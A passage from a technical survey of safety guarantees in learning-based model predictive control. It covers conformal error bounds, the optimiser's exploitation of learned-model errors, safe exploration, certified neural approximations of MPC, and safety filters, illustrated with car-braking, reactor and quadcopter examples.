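
- *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses an adaptive version that adjusts the quantile as new errors come in. This corrects the rate of misses over time, and the misses that trigger the correction have by then already happened.
- *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) enlarges the bounds to cover every operating distribution within a given distance of the calibration distribution. Someone has to choose that distance.
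- *When Environments Shift* (2026) proves that an MPC controller using such enlarged regions is safe with high probability, provided that the regions are valid and the planning problem has a solution at every step. The second condition is the recursive feasibility that a terminal set would have to secure.

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give nearby calibration points more weight than distant ones. One network predicts the next state, another the shape and size of the likely error, and the calibration scales the result into an ellipsoid around each predicted state. The planner tightens its constraints accordingly. If w_i is the weight of calibration point i, and d_i measures how much the distribution of the scores changes when that point and the new one swap places, the bound holds with probability at least

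1 − α − Σ w_i d_i.

The last term accounts for the shift. Nobody can compute it, because it depends on errors in states without data, so Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes gradually from one state to the next.

The method was tested in simulation with ten runs per controller. A simulated car had to cross a strip where it steered and accelerated differently, and the training data did not cover that strip. Plain MPC with the learned model failed in two runs, a version with a fixed error radius in one, and the version with ellipsoids in none. A simulated quadcopter completed eight runs with the ellipsoids and four with plain MPC. One of the two failures with the ellipsoids was numerical, not a collision. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance in either comparison. The average computing time per step rose from 54 to 130 ms for the car and from 63 to 222 ms for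 the quadcopter.

In another run, which matters more for safety, the car started outside its training region. The prediction errors at first lay outside the ellipsoids, and moved inside only as the controller added new measurements to the calibration set. The bound was therefore wrong when the car first drove in the unfamiliar region, where it was most needed.

The guarantee also weakens with each new plan. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.1/15 per step, and these probabilities add up. After 150 plans, or 15 seconds at ten plans per second, the sum reaches one and the theorem no longer gives any guarantee, even without any shift. The sum is a worst-case bound, so the true risk may be much lower, but that can't be established from the proof.

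### Why the optimiser finds the model's mistakes

Even on the same road, feedback can take a plant away from the data used to train and calibrate its learned model. Suppose both datasets come from a cautious driver who always starts braking gently at 60 m. A planner using the resulting model calculates that it can wait until 33 m and then brake with full force, which the driver never did. Engineers can collect new data under the new controller, but recalibrating changes the margins and therefore the plans, so the data shift again.

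The optimiser adds a selection effect. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the model's cost estimate for each is off by an independent random amount that averages zero. The optimiser picks the plan whose cost the model underestimates most, on average by about 2.5 standard deviations. So even an unbiased model underestimates the cost of nearly every plan the controller carries out. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that optimisers naturally exploit inaccuracies that make predicted performance look high. For example, if the cost function rewards speed, a car will brake latest where the model most overestimates how well its brakes work.

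*CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a planner for a simulated four-legged robot that finds its way through a maze from images. The planner used a fixed learned model to improve each plan in up to 90 optimisation steps. From each of 720 saved states, the experiment compared the progress the model predicted with the progress the robot made when the simulator carried out the same inputs. Further optimisation mainly increased the predicted progress and did little to increase the actual progress.

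In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm had to move a cube, and one learned model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the gripper missed. A better search for actions can't correct this prediction error. Retraining the model on the failed attempts, and then the planner on the new model, raised the success rate on hard tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% for this model and from 66.6% to 84.8% for another. But this method requires failures to happen first, which is acceptable when moving a cube in a simulator but not when controlling a reactor.

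Other experiments found little exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences, which it attributes to the short horizon and replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether optimisers that follow gradients exploit a model more than those that sample plans at random. With a ten-step horizon, every planner overestimated its return by a similar amount (2.05 to 2.19). At 20 and 30 steps, the purely gradient-based planner overestimated the most, but a hybrid of the two kinds was no worse than sampling. Part of the overestimation came from the learned value function, whose training favours high estimates. Exploitation therefore seems to depend more on the task, the horizon and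 the data than on the type of optimiser. None of these experiments measured how far a plant overshoots a hard limit, and the average gap in returns can be small even if a few errors near a limit are large.

The usual remedy is to discourage the controller from visiting unfamiliar states. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two well-known reinforcement learning methods. MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. *Back on Track* (2026) generates candidate plans only close to what an existing policy would do, because implausible inputs take the model outside its training data. These methods reduce exploitation of the model's errors, but they depend on an uncertainty estimate or on a policy that is already decent, and a penalty does not guarantee that constraints are met.

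### One model for performance, another for safety

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, avoid the problem by keeping the learned model out of the constraints. Their controller predicts every candidate plan twice, with the same inputs:

- The nominal model, x̄⁺ = Ax̄ + Bu, is linear and never changes. Its error lies in a bounded set W. The planner checks all constraints, including the terminal set, on this model, with margins that cover every error in W.
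- The learned model, x̃⁺ = Ax̃ + Bu + O(x̃, u), adds a correction O, which may be a neural network and may change at every step. The planner uses it only to compute the cost.

This controller is recursively feasible and keeps the plant within its limits. The proof applies the shifted-plan argument to the nominal model and doesn't involve O. If the network is badly trained, the optimiser can exploit its mistakes and choose a plan that performs poorly, but only from among the plans that are safe for every error in W.

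The car's nominal model might give full braking as 5.5 ± 0.5 m/s². Whatever the network predicts, every plan must leave enough room to stop at 5 m/s², so the car starts braking with 40 m left on the wet road and stops in time. It brakes just as early on a dry road, even after a thousand dry stops. Aswani and colleagues deliberately do not relax the constraints as the learned model improves, because a slightly wrong learned model can make a controller arbitrarily bad.

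Aswani and colleagues tested the design on real equipment. On a small four-rotor helicopter, they deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the controller still kept the aircraft from crashing into the ground. Such tests are rare in this literature and more informative than another success rate, although they don't report the number of flights. With the learning algorithm working normally, the same helicopter caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it. In a single room, the controller used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler ones.

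The design's theory covers only a linear nominal model and a plant whose sensors measure the full state with at most bounded noise. If the plant is strongly nonlinear, W has to be large, and the margins may then leave no feasible plan.

### Learning while the plant runs

To recover the 6.7 m on dry roads, a controller has to tighten its error bound during operation by collecting data in states where its model of the plant is still uncertain. Safe exploration collects this data while always keeping a path back to safe states.

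Koller and colleagues start from a known model h, a Gaussian process for the error g, and a backup controller that keeps the plant within its limits once it is inside a small safe region. An earlier version of the scheme appeared in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018). At each step the planner works as follows:

1. It computes, for a candidate plan, a sequence of ellipsoids that contain the true state with high probability. Each ellipsoid allows for the statistical error βσ and for the error of approximating a curved function by a simpler one.
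2. It accepts the plan only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside the safe region.
3. It applies the first input, measures the result and updates the Gaussian process.
4. If it finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one and then hands over to the backup controller.

By the theorem, the probability that the plant never leaves its limits is at least 1 − δ, however long it runs. This is much stronger than guaranteeing a fixed probability at each step. Returning to safety usually takes less time than the task, so the planner also computes a longer plan for performance, which has the same first input as the safe plan.

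The best length for the return plan depends on how much the controller has already learned. In simulated exploration with a pendulum, a one-step return plan kept the controller close to the safe region, and it soon stopped learning anything new. Four steps worked best. With five, the ellipsoids grew so large that the controller became too cautious.

In a second simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target near the end of a rail. Koller and colleagues repeated eight episodes six times, giving 48 runs per setting. A controller with probabilistic constraints but no return plan failed in 87.5% of runs with a horizon of 5 steps, 10.4% with 10 and 18.7% with 15. With a two-step return plan, no runs failed at any horizon, though no failures in 48 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. At short horizons, the cost in the last episode exceeded 1,000 with the return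 plan, compared with 282 for successful runs without it. At 15 steps, the costs were 163 and 153.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to process control, using a linear model and a Gaussian process for the dynamics that the linear model doesn't capture. It reports no constraint violations on a mathematical benchmark or a three-tank process, and leaves hardware tests to future work.

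Stronger results are possible when only a few physical parameters, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, are unknown. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) starts from a bounded set that contains the true parameters. Each measured transition rules out some values, and the update never increases the uncertainty about any parameter. The planner also calculates in advance how much a plan is guaranteed to reduce this uncertainty under the worst possible noise, so it can use smaller margins later in the plan. The paper tests the method on a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables and eight unknown joint-damping values, and on a small Crazyflie drone that learned in flight how much acceleration its thrust produced.

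The car could do the same. Suppose its designers know that full braking gives between 5 and 6 m/s². Far from the wall, the car brakes briefly at half force and measures 3 m/s², give or take 0.1. If deceleration is proportional to braking force, full braking must give at least 5.8 m/s², so the car can stop from 20 m/s in 34.5 m, which recovers 5.5 of the 6.7 m. But a wet road may leave gentle braking unchanged and only lower the maximum. In that case the half-force test gives the same result, but the proportional model is wrong, and a car that relies on the narrower bound hits the wall.

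### Can anyone check the assumptions?

That example illustrates the main objection to all these guarantees, which is that nobody can confirm their conditions on the real plant. The guarantees hold if the error stays in W or if g is no more complex than B, but checking either condition would take measurements in the states the controller is supposed to avoid. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that no such bound is possible for arbitrary functions.

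The experiments don't resolve the objection. Aswani and colleagues argue that it is harmless to assume the error is bounded, since every continuous function is bounded on a bounded region. This shows that the bound W exists, but the controller needs to know its size. They suggest estimating W from the errors left over after fitting the model, which are measured only where there is data. In their simulation of a jet-engine compressor, they derived W from the true equations and added a "subjectively-chosen" margin. Koller and colleagues found the theoretical β too cautious and set it to 2. They also designed the backup controller from a linear approximation of the true system, which a real user wouldn't have. The zero failures therefore support the method when a good backup controller is available, but leave open whether one can be built for an unknown plant.

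MPC with a purely physical model has the same problem, since nobody has proved a bound on gusts of wind either. But engineers have measured wind and tyre friction for decades and know their usual range, while a newly trained network has no such record.

Another reply is that measurements can disprove a bound, even though they can't confirm one. At every step the controller can check whether the measured state lies in the predicted set, and if it doesn't, the bound is wrong. On the wet road the check fails within moments of braking, but by then the car is 35 m from the wall and needs 40 m to stop. The check therefore protects the plant only if it detects the error early enough to prevent a constraint violation.

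The most convincing answer is to base the safety argument on a number that people can measure. In the two-model design, the bound concerns the nominal model, so the designers of the car need to know how weak its brakes can get on any road it will use. Test drivers can measure that on a wet track without knowing anything about neural networks. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², however, the car would need 200 m to stop. No one would accept that margin on every road, so the designers have to exclude ice from the bound and find some other way to keep the car off it. The bound on the nominal model also stays valid when the network is retrained, whereas a bound on the network itself would have to be measured again, so re-approval should be easier.

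## Can a neural network replace the optimiser without losing the guarantees?

A neural network can replace the optimiser without losing the guarantees in two ways. Engineers can bound the network's error in advance at every state the plant may reach and design the MPC to tolerate errors of that size, but this becomes impractical beyond a handful of state variables. Alternatively, the controller can check each of the network's plans against the prediction model before using it. This works for larger plants, but only as long as the model is accurate.

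Engineers replace the optimiser with a neural network to reduce computing time. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, designed an MPC controller for a simulated chemical reactor with control steps of 0.1 seconds. Solving its planning problem took 0.71 seconds on average, so each solution would have come about seven steps late. A network trained on the solver's solutions took 3 ms.

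For linear plants, an older method called explicit MPC computes the whole policy in advance. In the textbook example x⁺ = x + u, the policy consists of three straight pieces, and the controller only has to look up which piece applies. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and every extra step in the horizon adds constraints. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, note that the lookup tables soon become too large for the memory of small embedded computers or take too long to search. For nonlinear plants, the tables can only approximate the policy.

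### Training on the optimiser's answers

Approximate MPC moves the optimisation offline. Engineers solve the planning problem at many states, record the input the optimiser chooses at each one, and train a network to reproduce these inputs. The controller then runs only the network, which takes the same short time at every state.

For a simple policy, a very small network can be exact. The three pieces of the textbook policy add up to

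u = 1 − 0.6 max(0, x + 5/3) + 0.6 max(0, x − 5/3),

which is a network with two entries in its hidden layer. In practice training only gets close to the right function, and MPC leaves little room for error because its best plans often run right along a limit. Suppose the car's MPC controller starts full braking exactly 40 m from the wall, and the network outputs 4.8 m/s² where the optimiser would choose 5. The car hits the wall at 4 m/s.

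Gonzalez Arango and colleagues conclude that approximate MPC loses constraint satisfaction, recursive feasibility and stability unless its designers take specific steps to preserve them. They also find that most of the methods they reviewed had been demonstrated only in simulation.

### Designing the MPC for the network's error

One such step is to treat the network's error as a disturbance. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* gives the full argument. Let κ(x) be the MPC input at state x, and κ_NN(x) the network's output.

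1. Suppose the two differ by at most ε at every state the plant may reach. Running the network is then the same as running MPC with a disturbance of at most ε on its input.
2. Let L_f,u be the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. The next state then differs from the one MPC would have produced by at most L_f,u·ε.
3. Let L_f,x be the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, so that two nearby states move apart by at most this factor in one step. After n steps, the plant is at most r_n = L_f,u·ε·(1 + L_f,x + … + L_f,x^(n−1)) from where the plan predicted.
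4. The planner therefore keeps a distance of r_n from the state limits n steps ahead, and a distance of ε from the input limits.
5. The terminal set needs some room as well, because the disturbance can push the end of the shifted plan out of it. The simple controller that acts there must be able to bring every state in a slightly larger set back into the terminal set within one step.

An MPC controller designed this way is recursively feasible under every disturbance of at most L_f,u·ε. The network's error acts as such a disturbance, so recursive feasibility still holds when the network replaces the optimiser. The stability guarantee becomes weaker, ensuring only that the plant settles near the target.

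In the car example, let ε be 0.2 m/s². The planner may then use at most 4.8 m/s² to stay clear of the input limit, and the network may deliver as little as 4.6 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s at 4.6 m/s² takes 43.5 m, so the car has to brake 3.5 m earlier than it would with the optimiser. The engineers have to choose ε before training because the network must imitate the more cautious controller. After training, they have to show that the network stays within ε of that controller everywhere.

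### Testing the error bound on simulated runs

Hertneck and colleagues test the bound statistically. They draw starting states at random, simulate the plant under the network until it reaches the terminal set, and compute what MPC would have done at every state along the way. A run passes if the network's error never exceeds ε. Let μ be the probability that a random run passes, and m the fraction that passed among p simulated runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by t or more with probability at most

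2 exp(−2pt²).

For their reactor, the permitted error was 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. They trained the network on 1.6 million states solved by the optimiser, then simulated 34,980 runs, of which 99.87% passed. At 99% confidence the margin t is 0.0087, and subtracting it from the pass rate of 0.9987 gives 0.99. So, with 99% confidence, the controller is safe and stable from at least 99% of starting states. A run that fails the test may still stay within the limits, but the design no longer guarantees it. The procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

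The remaining 1% of starting states may all lie in one part of the feasible region, such as the states that require the hardest braking. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, but the procedure adds runs until the test passes, so the true confidence may be somewhat lower than 99%. When failures are rare, the inequality requires far more runs than necessary. Even if every run had passed, it would have required about 26,500, while an exact calculation for pass-or-fail tests requires only 459.

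### Covering every state

A guarantee for all states, rather than most, has to cover the gaps between the tested ones. The Lipschitz bound from the first section does this. If the network's error is at most ε_D at every training state, then at a distance r from the nearest one it is at most ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)·r, where L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the MPC policy and the network. The error stays within ε if every state has a training state within the distance

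δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN).

The bound is easier to apply here than to a learned model of the plant, because the network approximates the MPC policy, which is software that engineers can run at any state.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* applies the bound to a simulated reactor with four concentrations as its state. The input is the concentration of one feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L, and the permitted error ε is 0.05, or a tenth of that range. With ε_D = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.1531 and L_NN = 3.5,

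δ = (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.1531 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006 mol/L.

Each concentration may vary by 0.4 mol/L, so the training states have to lie very close together. Covering the feasible region took 6,417,883 states, and solving a separate optimisation problem for each takes about 37 hours at the solver's average speed. The software rescaled the network's matrices after each training update to keep L_NN below 3.5. The largest error on the training states was 0.0014, under the 0.01 allowed.

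In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, neither the network nor the robust MPC broke a limit. The network's largest error over these 16,000 steps was 0.00086, nearly 60 times smaller than the error the MPC was designed to tolerate. The average computing time fell from 20.73 to 0.59 ms, and the longest from 85.79 to 1.85 ms. This reactor didn't need the extra speed, since its control step lasts 30 seconds. The test shows that the method works with four state variables, but with margins much wider than the errors that occurred.

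#### How certain is the certificate?

L_MPC is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from measuring the slope of the MPC policy at 10,000 states, and the slope could be steeper between them. If it reached 10 in some region, the bound there would be 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.006, or about 0.09, and the guarantee for ε = 0.05 would no longer hold.

MPC policies are often steep in narrow regions. For example, when the car travels at 20 m/s with the terminal set S and plans a single step of 0.1 seconds ahead, it doesn't brake at 42 m from the wall but brakes with full force at 40 m. The slope is about 2.5 m/s² per metre between these distances and zero farther away. An engineer whose test states all lie more than 42 m from the wall would therefore estimate L_MPC as zero.

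The policy can jump where different constraints become active or the solver switches to another local optimum. The theorem therefore also requires the nearby training state to lie in the same smooth region as x, which close spacing alone does not ensure. The feasible region is also an estimate, from a grid of 194,481 states. The guarantee is deterministic if these estimates are right. The 16,000 error-free steps are consistent with the estimates being right but can't prove it.

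#### The cost of more states and larger errors

The number of training states grows roughly as (R/δ)ⁿ, where R is the width of the region and n the number of state variables. For the reactor, R/δ is about 67, so each additional concentration would multiply that number by 67. With six concentrations, the method would need about 28 billion solved problems, or nearly 19 years of computing at the same speed, though the network itself would still run just as fast.

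Permitting a larger error ε allows wider spacing, but then the MPC has to keep farther away from its limits. The same paper illustrates this with a simulated drone that moves only up and down. Its altitude may vary by 60 m and its vertical speed by 50 m/s, and the permitted error is 3 N in a thrust between −30 and 30 N. The plant's constants are L_f,x = 1.05 and L_f,u = 0.05, and a small allowance of 0.001 covers other disturbances. At 29 steps ahead the margin is

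r₂₉ = (1.05²⁹ − 1)/0.05 × (0.05 × 3 + 0.001) ≈ 9.4.

The planner keeps this margin at both ends of each range, which removes about 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. Twenty-nine steps cover less than 1.5 seconds of flight. The network does solve a timing problem for this drone. Each control step lasts 50 ms, and the optimiser took up to 214 ms, while the network never took more than 2 ms.

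The margins grow so fast because step 3 assumes that every deviation keeps growing. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier tightening method based on Lipschitz constants would have permitted an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ for their reactor network, which had a horizon of 180 steps. They used the fact that a suitable feedback law makes deviations from the plan shrink over time, which raised the permitted error to 0.0051, still only a quarter of a percent of the input range.

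### Checking each plan before using it

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, argue that a small error bound over the whole state space is hard to achieve for large systems. Their controller doesn't need such a bound because the network outputs the entire plan instead of only the first input, and the controller checks the plan before using it.

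The controller always keeps a reserve plan, made by removing the first input from the previous plan and adding one input from the terminal controller at the end. At each step it simulates the network's new plan with the prediction model. If the new plan meets every limit, ends in the terminal set and has an objective value no higher than the reserve plan's, the controller applies the new plan's first input. Otherwise it applies the first input of the reserve plan.

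The reserve plan is the shifted plan from the first section, so the arguments there for recursive feasibility and convergence apply whatever the network outputs. If the network output random numbers, the controller would mostly follow its old plan. The controller needs a safe plan to start with, which it has, for example, if the plant starts at rest or someone has solved the first problem offline.

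Suppose the car is 41 m from the wall at 20 m/s and has a stored plan that brakes in time. The network outputs a plan to coast for another second. In simulation, that plan leaves the car 21 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s, which is outside S, so the controller rejects it and brakes using the stored plan.

Hose and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a reactor with two state variables and a quadcopter with ten, flying near a wall:

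| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the reserve plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Computing time per step, with the check | 0.08 ms | 0.21 ms |

The quadcopter network was trained on 9.6 million solved states, which took 4,100 processor-core hours to compute. In ten dimensions, that is equivalent to a grid with only about five points per dimension, far too few for a coverage bound. In one run, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, but later plans would have led into the wall. The controller switched to the reserve plan for three steps and avoided the collision. A safe first plan is therefore little evidence that a network's later plans will be safe.

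The controller can use the reserve plan often even when the network's plans are safe. In the reactor, it rejected nearly half of the network's plans, almost always because the reserve plan had a slightly lower objective value. In the quadcopter, however, nearly three quarters of the rejected plans would have broken a state limit. Training the network on an MPC with tightened constraints makes its plans pass the check more often, because plans with small errors still stay within the real limits.

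The check took 0.15 ms for the quadcopter, about twice as long as running the network. Even so, the controller was about 10,000 times faster than the solver. Part of that gap arose because the solver was slowed by starting each problem without the previous solution as a first guess. The check was also ten times faster than a single solver iteration, and stopping the solver after one iteration may give an unsafe plan.

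The guarantee assumes that the model is exact, and Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work. A check based on the dry-road model would still let the car brake too late on a wet road, so the check needs an error bound like those in the previous section.

### Correcting the network's output

For linear plants, an established method replaces an unsafe network output with the closest input that takes the plant to a state where the MPC problem still has a solution. This projection requires computing the full set of such states, which becomes very hard as the number of state variables grows.

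Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data*, use a set that is easier to compute. They start from a simple linear controller that can steer the plant to any of its resting points. For each resting point, software computes the states from which this controller reaches it without breaking a limit. At every step, the governor picks a resting point that the controller can safely reach from the current state, choosing the one that brings the controller's input closest to the network's, and applies that input. The next step always has a solution because the governor can keep the same resting point.

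Near the target, the linear controller takes over completely, so the network's error can't keep the plant from settling. In an example with two state variables, the network learned from the optimiser's solutions at only 100 states, and its governed runs stayed within the limits and reached the target.

The governor's region of permitted starting states was clearly smaller than that of MPC with a ten-step horizon, and about as large as that of MPC with a three-step horizon. The governor took 1.20 seconds for fifty control steps, compared with 8.53 seconds for ten-step MPC. Projection and one-step MPC each took 1.21 seconds, so the governor's advantage over projection is easier preparation. The governor still solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The next section covers filters that work with any policy, including filters for nonlinear plants.

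### Training without solved examples

All the networks so far learned from examples produced by an optimiser, which had to solve up to millions of problems first. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2020) presents a method that doesn't need these examples. In differentiable predictive control, software simulates the model and the network together over the horizon, from many sampled starting states. It adds up the MPC cost and a penalty for every broken limit, then calculates how a small change in each network weight would change the total. A weight affects the first input, which affects the next state, which affects every later input and cost, and the chain rule combines these effects. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the total.

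The textbook plant x⁺ = x + u shows the principle. Let the policy be u = −kx with a single adjustable number k, and let the cost be the sum of the squared states and inputs over two steps. Close to zero, where the input limits don't matter, the simulated cost from a starting state x is x² times

1 + k² + (1 − k)² + k²(1 − k)² + (1 − k)⁴.

Lowering this step by step gives k ≈ 0.59 without solving the MPC problem. The MPC policy uses k = 3/5. The two values differ slightly because the trained policy must use the same k at both steps, whereas the optimiser can choose each input separately.

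Drgoňa and colleagues apply the method to linear plants. In their simulations it trained faster than a network that imitates MPC, ran faster than an online solver and needed less memory than explicit MPC. But training treats the limits only as penalties, averaged over the sampled starting states, so the trained policy may break a limit in some states if this lowers the average cost. Their guarantee is again statistical, based on Hoeffding's inequality.

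#### Can training alone guarantee safety?

Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, look for a guarantee that holds in every state and needs no check while the plant runs. Let h(x) measure how much room is left before a limit. They add a second stage of training that pushes the network to satisfy

h(x⁺) > (1 − η)·h(x)

at every training state, with η between 0 and 1, so that the remaining room never shrinks by more than the fraction η in one step. If the condition holds at a training state with a margin s, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it also holds at every state within a distance s/L. Each training state is thus the centre of a ball of safe states. Because the region to be covered is closed and bounded, a finite number of such balls is enough to cover it.

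The theorem doesn't give that number, and Wu and Drgoňa describe it as an existence result. Their argument that more data can only reduce violations also has a gap, because it treats the balls from earlier training states as fixed. Retraining on more data changes the network, and with it the size of every ball. After training, engineers can still compute the balls and check whether they cover the region, but the work this takes grows with dimension, as the size of the reactor's training set does.

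In simulation, violations did fall to zero as the training set grew. After training on 1,000 random maps with obstacles, a wheeled robot had no collisions on 1,000 new maps. For an unstable linear plant, 96.4% of test runs reached the target after training from 50 starting states, and all did after training from 100. A quadcopter model with twelve state variables needed only 16 starting states for all 2,000 test runs to succeed. Sixteen runs can hardly cover a twelve-dimensional region with balls unless each ball is nearly as large as the region. The quadcopter result therefore seems to reflect how well the network generalises, which the theorem does not address.

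Wu and Drgoňa object that online filters slow a learned policy down and can make its trajectories worse. The objection about speed is weak where the filter needs only a forward simulation, which took Hose and colleagues just 0.15 ms.

#### Combining the two

In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) train a network through the model and then check its plans online. The training loss penalises plans with a higher cost than the reserve plan, so the network learns to pass the check. Training took between 0.2 and 1.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 37 hours for Hose and colleagues' quadcopter network. The team still used an MPC solver beforehand to select the starting states from which a safe plan exists.

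They also relax the rule that a new plan may cost no more than the reserve plan. Near the target both costs are close to zero, and the strict rule rejects plans over tiny differences. The new plan's cost may now exceed the reserve plan's by at most a fixed fraction of the previous step's stage cost. If the fraction is 0.9, the total cost still falls at each step by at least a tenth of the stage cost, which is enough for the plant to converge. On a simulated robot arm, this raised the share of the network's plans that the controller used from 4.4% to 97.1%.

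Clement and colleagues tested the method on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm, with three networks per task and 3,000 runs per network. Without the check, the networks broke a limit in 0.6–7.0% of runs. With the check, no run broke a limit, the controller used 97.2–99.1% of the network's plans, and the average cost was within 0.3% of full MPC. The controller took 0.32–0.46 ms per decision, while the solver averaged 12–35 ms. On the quadcopter, the controller was about 60 times faster than the solver, which is probably a fairer estimate of the gain than four orders of magnitude.

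The simulated plants matched the model exactly, so the proof already implied that there would be no violations. The exact match also meant that replanning made little difference. A controller that solved the MPC problem once and then only followed the reserve plan had a cost at most 1.59% higher than full MPC, and on the robot arm it did slightly better than the network. The network helped more when the first plan was poor. Following that plan gave a cost 11–71% higher than full MPC, depending on the task, and the network reduced this excess to 0.1–5.3%.

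Replanning matters on a real plant mainly because of disturbances and measurement errors, which the proof leaves out. Clement and colleagues tested the robot arm with noisy measurements, but without the online check. Errors of up to 0.001 rad in the joint angles and 0.001 rad/s in the joint speeds lowered the success rate of full MPC by 49 percentage points. The network kept its noise-free success rate of 91.3% even with errors ten times as large.

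## Can a safety filter make an untrusted controller safe?

A safety filter can keep a plant within its limits whatever the policy does, provided that the filter has a correct model, a correct state estimate and a working fallback. Unlike Hose and colleagues' check, which needs a network that outputs a whole plan, a safety filter needs only the next control input, so the policy can be a neural network, conventional software or a person.

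The policy proposes an input u_des, and a small trusted module decides which input the plant receives. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the module must keep the plant safe and should keep the input as close to u_des as safety allows. The safety argument involves only the module, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the argument.

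Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and a policy asks for an acceleration of +2 m/s² over the next 0.2 seconds. The car would then be 41.0 m from the wall at 20.4 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.4²/10 = 41.6 m, so the next state lies outside the safe set S. The filter looks for the closest acceleration a that keeps the next state inside:

45 − 0.2 × 20 − 0.02a ≥ (20 + 0.2a)²/10.

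The largest solution is about +1.2 m/s², and the filter passes that instead of +2. The car is now on the edge of S, so at the next step the filter has to brake at almost 5 m/s², whatever the policy outputs.

This calculation was easy because S has a simple formula. For most plants no such formula is known, and the main kinds of filter differ in how they work without one.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

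Let r(x) be the room left before a limit, which for the car is the distance d. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes V(x), the least room the plant will ever have if it receives the best possible inputs from x onwards. In discrete time,

V(x) = min{ r(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Software lays a grid over the state space, sets V = r everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Negative values spread backwards from the states that break a limit to the states from which a violation is unavoidable. The set where V(x) ≥ 0 is then the largest safe set, apart from grid errors. To allow for disturbances, the software evaluates each input under the worst w for that input, then chooses the best input.

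For the car, V = d − v²/10 is the gap between the car and the wall once the car has stopped, which is 5 m in the example. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of formula for a craft moving in a straight line.

Once V is stored, the filter only has to look up values while the plant runs. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points and a quadcopter with ten state variables needs 10²⁰. For larger plants, researchers therefore train networks to approximate V, which brings back the problem of learned safe sets that are slightly too large.

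### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b(x) is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The designer supplies it, and at each step the filter chooses the input u that minimises

|u − u_des|² subject to b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)).

The function α increases with b and never exceeds it, so b can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative. The simplest choice is α(b) = γb, which lets b fall by at most a fraction γ of its current value at each step. Wu and Drgoňa impose a similar condition in training.

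The car can use b = d − v²/10, and γ then determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 1, the filter passes +1.2 m/s², as before. With γ = 0.2, it must keep at least 4 of b's 5 metres, so it brakes at 3.7 m/s². If the car were coasting at 20 m/s, the filter would start braking 60 m from the wall with γ = 0.2 and 44 m from it with γ = 1.

Schoellig and colleagues note that in continuous time, if the input enters the dynamics linearly, the constraint is linear in u and the filter becomes a quadratic program. That makes barrier functions practical on fast robots. But finding b is hard for nonlinear plants. The obvious candidate for the car, b = d, fails because close to the wall at 20 m/s, no permitted braking satisfies the condition, so the filter has no input to return. Even a valid b usually describes only part of the largest safe set. Engineers can also train a network to serve as b, but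 they then have to prove that it is valid, which the next section covers.

### Predictive safety filters and shielding

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the safe set. It solves the planning problem from the first section with a different objective. It chooses inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

|u(0) − u_des|²

while the plan meets every limit and ends in a terminal set, and then applies u(0). If some safe plan starts with u_des, the policy's input passes unchanged. The shifted-plan argument guarantees that a solution exists at the next step too.

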